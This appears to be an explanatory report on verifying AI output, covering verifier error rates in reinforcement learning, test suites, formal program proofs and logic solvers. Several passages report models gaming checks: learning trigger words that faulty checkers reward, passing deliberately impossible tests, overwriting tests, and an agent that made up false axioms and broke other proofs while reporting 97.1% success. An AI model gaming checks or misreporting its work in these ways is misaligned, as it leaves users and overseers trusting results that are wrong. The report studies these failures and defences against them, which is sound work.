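In the terms used here, J = 1 − α − (1 − β) = β − α. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. J is then 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so the model has a weaker signal to learn from. At J = 0 there is no signal, and below 0 training favours wrong answers. The main score in *VerifierBench* is J multiplied by 100, and it ranged from 10.6 to 62.1.

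A checker that is good for filtering may be poor for training. If it accepts 10% of right answers (β = 0.1) and 1% of wrong ones (α = 0.01), an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by ten, but J, the difference between the two rates, is only 0.09.

Random errors mostly slow learning, and models can learn despite many of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the scores on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% when the scores were correct. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of scores were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4, so J alone does not determine how well training works, even when errors are random.

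It is much less informative about errors that the model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. Another accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write code-like text and invent its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

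The effect of rewarding a word depended on the behaviour that came with it. Answers that began with "Certainly" tended to be better than average, while answers in the style of code tended to be worse, so rewarding code-style answers taught the model to do the task badly. The initial error rate α predicted little about the results. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. Limiting these errors to numbers on one side of the right one reduced the initial α but led to worse results.

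False rejections did less damage, even when they were extreme. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, nearly all correct answers scored zero at first, but one model switched to answering in Chinese and kept improving.

Occasional use of a correct checker can limit the harm. Using one at every tenth training step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and in most cases the model kept producing the trigger.

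These experiments used arithmetic and planted faults, and the evidence from real test suites is more mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on the original, weak MBPP tests. Wrong programs that passed the tests raised training scores by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed, and the effect did not grow over 800 steps. In another study, models could overwrite the tests, and two of eight learned to do so. When six models had first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed tests being overwritten, two of them began overwriting tests within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

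### How often models fit code to tests

A program may pass its tests because it is correct, so measuring test-fitting requires tests that no correct program can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tests by changing expected results to contradict the requirement. They told the models to follow the requirement, and to stop and report the problem if a test conflicted with it. Any pass therefore meant that the model had fitted its work to the tests.

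GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result. A model could pass these tasks only by cheating, so the rates don't measure how often it cheats in ordinary work.

The problem persists in models newer than the 2025 ones in that study. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts as cheating both exploiting faults in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids, so its definition is broader than fitting code to tests.

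The cheating made the evaluation hard to interpret. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a human, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

### Keeping tests independent

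Hiding the tests removes most of the opportunity to exploit them. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, models passed almost none of the impossible tasks. This is nearly inevitable, since a model can hardly match a wrong expected result that it cannot see. However, the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance. It also stopped them from editing the tests, but not from fitting the program to them.

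Instructions also made a difference, which varied by task and model. The table gives the percentage of self-contradictory tasks each model passed.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
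| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. But it is easy to offer, and when a model uses it, the user learns which test may be wrong.

Hidden tests are an independent check on a program only if their results aren't used to produce it. They lose that independence if a user sends each failure back to the model or keeps generating programs until one passes. A second set of hidden tests, run once on the final program, avoids this problem.

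Whoever writes the tests should work from the requirement without seeing the program. A fresh session is enough if the model misreads the requirement only occasionally, as in the 20% example, and a different model may help if it does so regularly. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing every condition in a test to something in the task, then varying whatever the task leaves open to see whether the test still accepts the result. They have not measured how well this works.

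Running each test on a correct program, as in the previous section, exposes the kind of defect that Rajan found, but it doesn't catch tests that accept everything. In some runs, Rajan first discarded tests that failed on the correct patch. A model judge in those runs said that certain tests would catch the wrong patch they targeted. Running the tests could settle 42 of those verdicts, and in 16 cases the test passed on both the correct patch and the wrong one. A test therefore has to pass on the right program and fail on a wrong one. Rajan later applied both conditions to 324 wrong fixes in training data and obtained working tests for 290.

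Most people checking new code have no correct program to compare it with, so they can only mutate the code they have. This finds weak tests, but not a misreading of the task that the code and tests share. Suppose the task is to sort a list and keep duplicates, but the program is `return sorted(set(xs))` and its test expects [1, 2, 3] from [3, 1, 3, 2]. The test correctly rejects the mutants `return xs` and `return []`. It also rejects `return sorted(xs)`, which is the correct program, so the mutation score counts that program as a caught fault.

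## Proving a program against a specification

A formal proof covers the inputs that tests leave out, but someone must first state in logic what the program has to do and then write a proof that a computer can check. When people wrote these proofs by hand, this was too much work for most software projects. Language models now write them much faster, but a finished proof still guarantees the same thing as before.

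### The procedure

Proving a program correct takes five steps:

1. Write the specification, with its precondition and postcondition.
2. Give each loop an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop.
3. Run a verifier that turns the program, specification and invariants into proof obligations. These are formulas that, if all of them are true, imply that the program meets the specification.
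4. Prove each obligation with an SMT solver or a proof assistant.
5. Find out why any obligation failed, and repair the program, the invariants, the proof or the specification.

In Dafny, the programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. Dafny passes the resulting proof obligations to an SMT solver, which tries to prove them without help until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Verus does the same for Rust programs. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq usually needs a person or a model to write the proof, and its kernel then checks each step.

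Some tools generate the obligations inside a proof assistant. Lean (2026), the project that develops the Lean proof assistant, lists three such tools, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean, but reports that this approach has not scaled so far. Microsoft nevertheless uses Aeneas for its cryptographic library SymCrypt. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the team turns an algorithm from a published standard into a formal specification, translates the Rust code into a Lean model, and proves that the two agree.

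### What a proof guarantees

Let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the program. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, write the guarantee as:

for all x and y, if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y)

In words, for every input that satisfies the precondition, the result satisfies the postcondition. The formula does not constrain the result for other inputs. If no input satisfies P, the formula is true of every program. Nair and colleagues built a specification with this fault to show how easily it can be missed. Its postcondition classified every test case correctly, but its precondition rejected every input the program had to handle.

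The formula also assumes that the program returns a result. Partial correctness means that if the program finishes, its result satisfies the postcondition. Total correctness also requires the program to finish on every input that satisfies the precondition. A program that loops forever is partially correct for any postcondition, because it never returns a wrong result. Anyone relying on a proof therefore needs to know which of the two it establishes.

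### The larger of two numbers

A short program shows how a verifier gets from code to formulas. It sets m to the larger of the integers a and b:

```
if a >= b:
    m = a
else:
    m = b
```

The precondition is only that a and b are integers. The postcondition Q is that m ≥ a, m ≥ b, and either m = a or m = b. Without the last part, a program could satisfy Q by returning any number larger than both.

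The weakest precondition of a program, written wp(program, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting values that guarantees Q at the end. The verifier computes it by working backwards from Q, with one rule for each kind of statement. The symbol ⇒ means "implies".

- wp(m = e, Q) is Q with e in place of m.
- wp(S; T, Q), for S followed by T, is wp(S, wp(T, Q)).
- wp(if c: S else: T, Q) is (c ⇒ wp(S, Q)) and (not c ⇒ wp(T, Q)).

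In the first branch, putting a in place of m gives a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and either a = a or a = b. This simplifies to a ≥ b. The second branch gives b ≥ a in the same way. The rule for `if` combines them:

(a ≥ b ⇒ a ≥ b) and (a < b ⇒ b ≥ a)

Both halves are true for all integers, so the program needs no further condition. This completes the proof, which covers infinitely many pairs of inputs in a few lines of algebra.

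Now suppose the programmer typed `a <= b` by mistake. The combined condition becomes:

(a ≤ b ⇒ a ≥ b) and (a > b ⇒ b ≥ a)

This is true only when a = b. An SMT solver finds the problem by searching for values that make the obligation false. It might return a = 1 and b = 2, for which the program gives 1. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the obligation is true.

### Loops

The rules above do not extend directly to loops, because the verifier does not know in advance how many times a loop will run. The invariant, I, solves this problem. Write {P} S {Q} for the claim that if P holds before S runs and S finishes, Q holds afterwards. The loop rule is then:

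if {I and c} S {I}, then {I} while c: S {I and not c}

To prove that a loop meets a specification, the verifier must establish that I is true when the loop starts, that one pass through the loop keeps it true, and that I together with "not c" implies the postcondition. The following loop finds the largest number in a non-empty list:

```
m = xs[0]
i = 1
while i < len(xs):
    if xs[i] > m:
        m = xs[i]
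    i = i + 1
```

A suitable invariant is that i is between 1 and the length of the list, m is at least as large as each of the first i items, and m equals one of them. At the start, i is 1 and m is the first item, so the invariant holds. Each pass compares m with one more item and keeps the larger, as in the previous calculation, so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so m is the largest item in the list.

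The rule establishes only partial correctness. To prove total correctness, the verifier also needs an integer that never drops below zero and decreases with every pass through the loop, such as len(xs) − i here.

Finding the invariant is often the hardest part. If the programmer leaves out the condition that m equals one of the items, the solver can return the counterexample xs = [1, 2], i = 2 and m = 100, which satisfies the shortened invariant but violates the postcondition. The program is correct and never reaches that state, so only the invariant needs repair.

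### The sorting program

The postcondition for the sorting requirement has two clauses, which match the two rules from property-based testing: the result is in order, and it contains each integer as often as the input does. In Dafny, with xs as the input and ys as the result, they are:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, show a similar specification for the HumanEval problem of sorting only every third item in a list. The specification requires that the items at those positions be in order, that the items at all other positions stay the same, and that the output contain the same items as the input.

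To analyse `return sorted(set(xs))`, the verifier needs specifications for the two functions that the program calls. `set` keeps one copy of each value, and `sorted` puts the values it receives in order without adding or removing any. The first clause follows at once. Writing count(v, xs) for the number of times v occurs in xs, the second clause produces this obligation:

for every list xs and integer v, min(count(v, xs), 1) = count(v, xs)

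It is false whenever a value occurs more than once. The list [2, 2] is a counterexample because 2 occurs twice in the input but only once in the result, [2]. Running the program on [2, 2] confirms the fault, and the list is worth keeping as a test. As an earlier example showed, a hundred random tests can miss this fault, but a proof cannot, because the obligation covers every list.

Someone could make the proof succeed by adding the precondition that xs contains no repeated values. The proof would be valid, but it would not cover [2, 2], and every program that calls this one would have to pass it a list without repeats.

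### When a proof fails

A solver's answer about an obligation can mean different things for the program.

| Solver's answer | The obligation | The program |
|---|---|---|
| No values make it false | True | Meets this part of the specification |
| Certain values make it false | False | May be wrong; run it on the values or strengthen the invariant |
| Unknown, or out of time | Undecided | May be right or wrong |

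The last case is common even when the obligation is true. *DafnyCert* (2026), on a tool for certifying that Dafny specifications are strong enough, describes 72 methods for which Dafny could not prove a true statement unaided. Its attempts failed after a median of 3.7 seconds, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped. The proofs needed a median of 32 extra lines of guidance. In 59 cases the guidance included a lemma, a separately proved helper statement, and all of those lemmas needed recursive proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) adds that a proof can be difficult even when all the mathematical facts it needs are available, because the solver has too many statements to combine.

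Yang and colleagues found the same problem when models wrote the proofs. Experts wrote and reviewed specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems, and six models tried to prove that each specification accepts known correct results. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved every case for only 50 problems. Because experts wrote the specifications, most of these failures probably reflect the limits of the provers. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

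*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* uses the term "prover-limited zone" for cases where a program passes its tests but the prover returns no verdict within the budget. It also gives examples that favour proof. For several faults that SWE-bench projects merged and later fixed, a formal specification distinguishes the faulty code from the fix, while the project's tests do not.

How much a failed proof should count depends on the rates from the first section. Measured against the specification, a sound verifier has α = 0, and β is the share of right programs for which the prover finds a proof. If 60% of programs are right and the prover succeeds on half of those, 43% of the programs left without a proof are still right. If it succeeds on 90% of the right programs, that figure falls to 13%. A failed proof is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when the prover is better, but only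 a counterexample that the program actually produces, or a proof that it breaks the specification, establishes a fault.

### What models can prove

In 2025, models were much better at writing programs than proofs. Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, scores code, specifications and proofs separately. According to its abstract, reproduced in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, and successful proofs for 3.6%, with one attempt per task.

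CLEVER, another Lean benchmark from 2025, has 161 tasks and a stricter standard. The model must write a specification, prove that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, write a program and prove that the program is correct. Yang and colleagues note that success rates were very low even for the best models, and that a failure doesn't show which part went wrong.

A third 2025 benchmark, by Bursuc and colleagues, introduced the word "vericoding" for writing a program and its proof from a given formal specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of its tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, but part of the gap is probably because Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver to fill in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out.

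A year later, Verina may have become too easy to measure further progress. Logical Intelligence (2026), an AI company, announced in May that its coding agent Aleph had scored 100% on it and that Verina's creators had confirmed the score. The company also claimed 94% on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of real-world software verification, compared with 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the rise since 2025 may come from allowing more attempts. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* also describes Verina's tasks as single functions with specifications already written, so even a perfect score does not show that models can prove any given program correct.

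Models have also written proofs well beyond short exercises. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* describes a ten-step procedure in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote verified versions of more than thirty published algorithms. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a network stays connected after any two points are removed.

### The size of a proof

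Proofs of whole systems are usually much longer than the programs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the operating system kernel seL4, which people verified by hand, has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that the code matches its specification has about 165,000 lines. When the team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took about a person-year.

Agents have made long proofs practical. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small engine for running JavaScript programs, with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean proof. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote both in four weeks. Ebner guided them with about 180 prompts, 68 of which only encouraged them to continue. By comparison, the whole seL4 effort took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof. The engine and its proof are not yet public, and an agent also wrote the paper, so for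 now the result rests on Ebner's account.

Finding proofs still takes much of the machine time. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), on verifying C libraries with Rocq, the proof stage took more than 82% of machine time on every benchmark measured. Maintaining proofs can become routine. In Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, proofs about a new part of the messaging service Signal run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code, and they flag any change that breaks a property they rely on.

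### A cryptographic library in half a day

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used their system, CryptoProver, to verify Curve25519-dalek, a library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. The paper is the source of the figures in an Inc. Russia report, which mistakenly said that an AI tool had verified the Signal protocol itself. The report said the work took half a day and cost less than $500, and that the same task had previously taken three specialists five months.

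CryptoProver received the specifications of the functions that other programs call, and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms, which are statements that the verifier, Verus, accepts without proof. The model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the intermediate specifications and the proofs. It could not weaken the final result by writing a trivial intermediate specification, because Verus still had to use it to derive the supplied specifications, which were fixed. A final run in a fresh environment completed 2,031 checks without an error. The five-month human effort is a poor comparison for the $466.99 cost, which excludes the work of writing the supplied specifications and library.

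An earlier version shows why acceptance by a verifier may not be enough. Over 24 runs costing $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs depended on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false for some inputs. Another five proofs had broken proofs in other parts of the library. The prompt had forbidden both inventing axioms and breaking other proofs. The only rule that a program enforced was against changing the specification, and the agent never broke it. The current system enforces all of these rules automatically.

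*SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for proofs about Rust programs, accepts a proof only if the executable code is byte-for-byte identical to the original and every precondition and postcondition is unchanged. The proof and anything it depends on must also not use `assume` or `admit`, commands that make the Verus verifier accept a statement without proof. A user who receives a proof from a model can apply similar rules.

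### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the Signal protocol. The work used AlphaProof Code, a system in which people direct agents that write specifications and proofs in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team verified a compiled copy, not the source code, of libsignal, the library that the Signal application uses.

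The specifications describe two main parts of the protocol, which Libnanews' *Signal* identifies as PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people establish a shared secret even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation. The properties to prove were confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. For example, someone who briefly gains access to a device should not be able to read messages from before or after that period.

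The team first defined the scope and prepared instructions for agents that would write specifications, write proofs or coordinate the work. The agents then wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and how Linux runs a program. People worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal statements. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification.

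Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions in the compiled library. Readers must trust the specifications and the description of the machine, which Libnanews puts at about 26,000 lines. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but an error in them could make the result misleading without causing any proof to fail.

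Agents then audited the work and marked 1% of the codebase for people to examine. If that means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to review, which is a substantial amount of work. The team concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and said that specifications took most of its effort.

The whole project took four weeks. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, adds that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation sped up the work. It also says that DeepMind did not disclose the cost and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified.

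To test whether the specifications could detect real faults, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. According to ETV Bharat, the system proved in each case that the faulty version was insecure. UA.News says the test showed that the protocol could not be verified with the bugs present. The first claim is much stronger, because a prover can also fail to verify correct code. Either way, two bugs are too few to estimate how many other faults the specifications would catch.

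The result does not cover the whole Signal application. Tom's Hardware points out that the proofs probably would not catch code added to the application to copy people's messages. The proofs also rely on assumptions about how the low-level cryptographic components behave, and do not verify those components. If one of them does not behave as assumed, the proofs remain valid but no longer guarantee that messages are secure.

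### What stands outside a proof

Every program proof depends on things it does not establish. The table compares three of the recent projects.

| | CryptoProver | AlphaProof Code | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code verified | Rust source of Curve25519-dalek | Compiled libsignal | Compiled JavaScript engine |
| Property | Results meet the functions' specifications | Confidentiality, authentication, some protection after compromise | The engine never crashes |
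| Main assumptions | Compiler, processor, trusted library | Processor and Linux models, low-level cryptography | Processor and Linux models |
| Time | 11.4 hours | Four weeks | Four weeks |

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. Verifying the compiled program removes this assumption, but the proof then needs a precise description of the processor, which can also contain errors. In Ebner's project, the tool that generated this description left out a pair of parentheses, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Even if the description is correct, a hardware failure may make the processor behave differently, or the timing of its operations may reveal information, which SafeJIT's proof does not cover.

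A package can contain both verified and unverified code. Sun and colleagues also verified chacha20, a Rust implementation of a widely used cipher, but only its portable version. The package also contains faster versions for particular processors, and the proof does not apply to programs that use them.

Two bugs in SafeJIT came from assumptions about the environment. After the engine writes new machine code, it calls Linux to clear the processor's cache of old instructions, but it did not check whether the call succeeded. It also stored memory addresses in a format that only works below 2^47, while the system could supply higher ones. The proof missed both bugs because its model of Linux included the same assumptions. Ebner asked an agent built on a different language model to assess the strength of the safety claim, and it found both problems in minutes. In the revised model of Linux, any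 request to the operating system may fail, and the system may supply memory at any address below 2^56.

### Faults found after verification

The same pattern appears in larger systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested and reviewed the code of three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, for example in the parts that sent messages or stored data. They found no errors in the verified protocols, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

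Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes a similar criticism. Its chief executive, Will Wilson, told Inc. Russia that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its tests then found further faults in the code. He added that a proof cannot protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. The article does not give the number of faults or specify whether any lay within the scope of the proofs. Faults in unverified code call for a wider proof or more tests, but if the specification permits a fault, the specification needs improving. A fault would show that the verifier itself was wrong only if the code violated the proved statement while all the statement's assumptions held.

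People who verify software for a living accept much of this criticism. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in the same article that specifications written by AI can create a false sense of security. In response to the two SafeJIT bugs, Ebner made the model of Linux more pessimistic and recommended reviewing the assumptions as carefully as the code.

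People who verify programs also still run tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote security software and checked it with the verifier GNATprove. GNATprove could not detect some defects, which the project resolved by comparing results with published answers, exchanging data with other implementations, or having people review the specifications. SafeJIT's theorem rules out crashes but not wrong answers, so an engine that calculated 2 + 2 as 5 could still satisfy it. Ebner therefore runs eleven test programs in four modes and compares the output with that of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system.

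## Checking reasoning and mathematics in logic

Computers can also use formal logic to check answers that are not programs. Once someone has written an argument's premises and conclusion as formulas, a computer can test whether the conclusion follows. This works for claims about contracts as well as theorems about prime numbers. The main difficulty with everyday arguments is the translation into formulas, because people leave out premises that seem obvious to them. In mathematics, computers now check proofs too long for anyone to read, and the remaining doubts are whether the theorem is stated correctly and whether the checking software is correct.

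### From an argument to a verdict

Checking an argument takes three steps:

1. Write each premise and the conclusion as a formula.
2. Ask an SMT solver whether the premises and the negated conclusion can all be true together.
3. Ask it whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true together.

If the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, the conclusion follows from them. The two answers together give the verdict.

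| Premises with the negated conclusion | Premises with the conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | The conclusion follows |
| Possible | Impossible | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| Possible | Possible | The premises leave it undetermined |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The third step is needed because of the case in the last row. Contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so a tool that skipped this step would report that the conclusion follows, and would report the same for its opposite.

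Suppose a company's policy reads: "An employee breaches this policy by disclosing confidential information to a third party, and in no other way." Ana, an employee, sent a confidential price list to a consultant. A user asks a language model whether she breached the policy, and it answers yes. To check this answer, let D mean that Ana disclosed the price list to the consultant, C that the list is confidential, T that the consultant is a third party, and B that Ana breached the policy. With ⇔ for "exactly when", the premises are:

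B ⇔ (D and C and T), D, C

The solver finds that the premises can be true while B is false, and returns T = false as an example. They can also be true along with B, if T is true. The verdict is "undetermined" because the premises don't specify whether a consultant is a third party. Adding T as a premise changes the verdict to "follows". If consultants are part of the company under another clause, the right premise is "not T", and the verdict becomes "contradicted". The encoding also assumes that Ana made no other disclosure, which is easy to overlook.

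Most readers would assume that a consultant is an outsider and agree with the model. The verdict "undetermined" is a false rejection if the user wants to know what a sensible reader would conclude, but it is correct if the user wants to know what the text establishes by itself.

### Accurate answers from unstated assumptions

*Know Your Limits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studied this problem on real contracts. It compared three methods of deciding whether a statement follows from a contract:

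- A language model gives the verdict directly.
- A language model reasons in a formal style and reaches the verdict itself.
- A language model translates the text into formulas, and an SMT solver reaches the verdict.

Adding structure improved performance, and formal reasoning by the model was the most accurate method. But the models often relied on assumptions that were not in the contract. The solver accepted only strictly valid inferences, so its verdicts were more conservative. Explicit prompting did not solve the problem, because the model's translations still lacked assumptions that the conclusions needed. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between valid inferences and unjustified assumptions, rather than models inventing facts.

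A method can score well this way if the people who label a benchmark also fill in background facts. Suppose they mark 50 of 100 statements as following from a contract, but 20 of those 50 need a fact that the contract leaves out. A solver given a perfect translation of the contract would return "undetermined" for those 20 and score at most 80%. A model that silently supplies the missing facts could score 100%, but its user would not know which 20 conclusions depended on them. Supplying unstated facts would also produce a wrong answer about Ana if the policy defined "third party" unusually.

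An undetermined verdict can still be useful, because the values the solver returns may identify the missing fact. In Ana's case, they point to T. The user can then look for a definition in the policy or add T as an explicit premise, which records what the conclusion depends on.

### Testing a translation on examples

A translation can also misstate what the text says explicitly. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) introduced Semantic Self-Verification, which tests each formula on small concrete cases.

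One of their examples is a law school admission puzzle about six technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs. One condition is that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might translate it in either of these ways:

- Wrong: for some type t, Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair t.
- Right: for every type t, Stacy and Yolanda do not both repair t.

The model also writes one case that the condition should allow, such as Stacy repairing radios and Yolanda televisions, and one that it should forbid, such as both repairing televisions. The solver then tests each case against the formula. The wrong formula fails because it allows both women to repair televisions as long as there is some other type that they do not both repair. The right formula passes. If a test fails, the model tries to work out whether the definitions, the formula or the case is wrong,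 and to fix it. If every condition passes and the encoding meets some general requirements, such as giving a single answer, the system marks its answer as verified.

The table shows the results with GPT-4 as percentages. Logic-LM, an earlier method, also translates problems for a solver but does not test the translation on cases.

| Dataset | Logic-LM accuracy | Accuracy with self-verification | Answers marked verified | Verified answers that match the key |
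|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 43.0 | 71.3 | 21.7 | 94.0 |
| FOLIO | 78.9 | 80.9 | 25.0 | 98.0 |
| LogicalDeduction | 87.6 | 89.7 | 43.7 | 100.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 83.2 | 100.0 | 66.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 79.7 | 98.0 | 75.2 | 98.7 |

About ten of roughly 1,000 verified answers disagreed with the answer keys. Raza and Milic-Frayling attribute all of these disagreements to errors in the datasets and report that every verified answer is right once those errors are corrected. But the law school set has only about 50 verified answers, so by the 3/n rule its error rate could be as high as 6% even if none of them is wrong.

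On those questions β is only about 0.3, and roughly two-thirds of the unverified answers were also right. A user can rely on most of the verified answers but learns little when verification fails. The method therefore suits someone who wants to check fewer answers by hand, and it reduces that number by about a fifth on the hardest dataset.

The same model writes the formula and the cases, so a misreading can affect both, as it can with code and tests. Repairing the formula can also introduce an assumption. In Ana's example, a model that takes consultants for outsiders might list as forbidden the case in which Ana sends a confidential price list to a consultant without breaching the policy. The original encoding allows that case, so the test fails and reveals the missing premise, T. But if the model then adds T to the encoding, the test passes and the verified answer rests on an assumption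 the user never approved.

### Checking a solution one step at a time

A long mathematical solution is hard to translate into formal logic as a whole, but may be easy to translate step by step. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn each step into a Lean statement, with the earlier result as the premise and the new result as the goal. An automated prover then looks for a proof.

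In one example, the problem is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. One step of the solution replaces the three factors with their remainders, 4, 6 and 1. In Lean, this step becomes the statement that if n ≡ 2 (mod 7), then (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) ≡ 4 × 6 × 1 (mod 7). The prover proves it by computing each factor's remainder. The product of the remainders is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so the answer is 3.

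Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found no proof. Failure to find a proof is as ambiguous here as it is for a program, and the model may also have mistranslated the step. Geometry and combinatorics are particularly hard to express in Lean.

Liu and colleagues found that provers could prove more than 80% of the statements with a limited number of attempts. If each step in a correct solution independently had an 80% chance of being proved, only about a third of correct five-step solutions would have a proof for every step. The method therefore doesn't require every step to be proved. A small neural network converts the sequence of states into a score, which the system combines with another model's estimate of whether the solution will reach the right answer. The combined score helps to choose among several solutions.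 Liu and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, but a high score doesn't prove that the answer is right.

A solution can have a proof for every step and still be wrong if it starts from a misreading of the problem. If the problem is misread as n ≡ 3, the steps are valid and provable (the factors leave remainders of 5, 0 and 2, so the product leaves 0), but the answer is wrong.

### What a kernel checks

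Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem states that if "P and Q" is true, so is "Q and P". The second line is the proof term, a function that takes a proof h of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". The first half of h, written h.1, proves P, and the second half, h.2, proves Q. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ therefore proves "Q and P", and the kernel accepts it. The kernel would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because that pair proves "P and Q" instead.

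People and language models rarely write such terms directly. They use tactics, which are programs that construct the terms. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but a correct kernel will reject any wrong proof it produces.

An SMT solver's verdict depends on much more code, unless the solver also produces a proof that another program can check. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a team found and fixed a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver. The bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

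### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2. The function's zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

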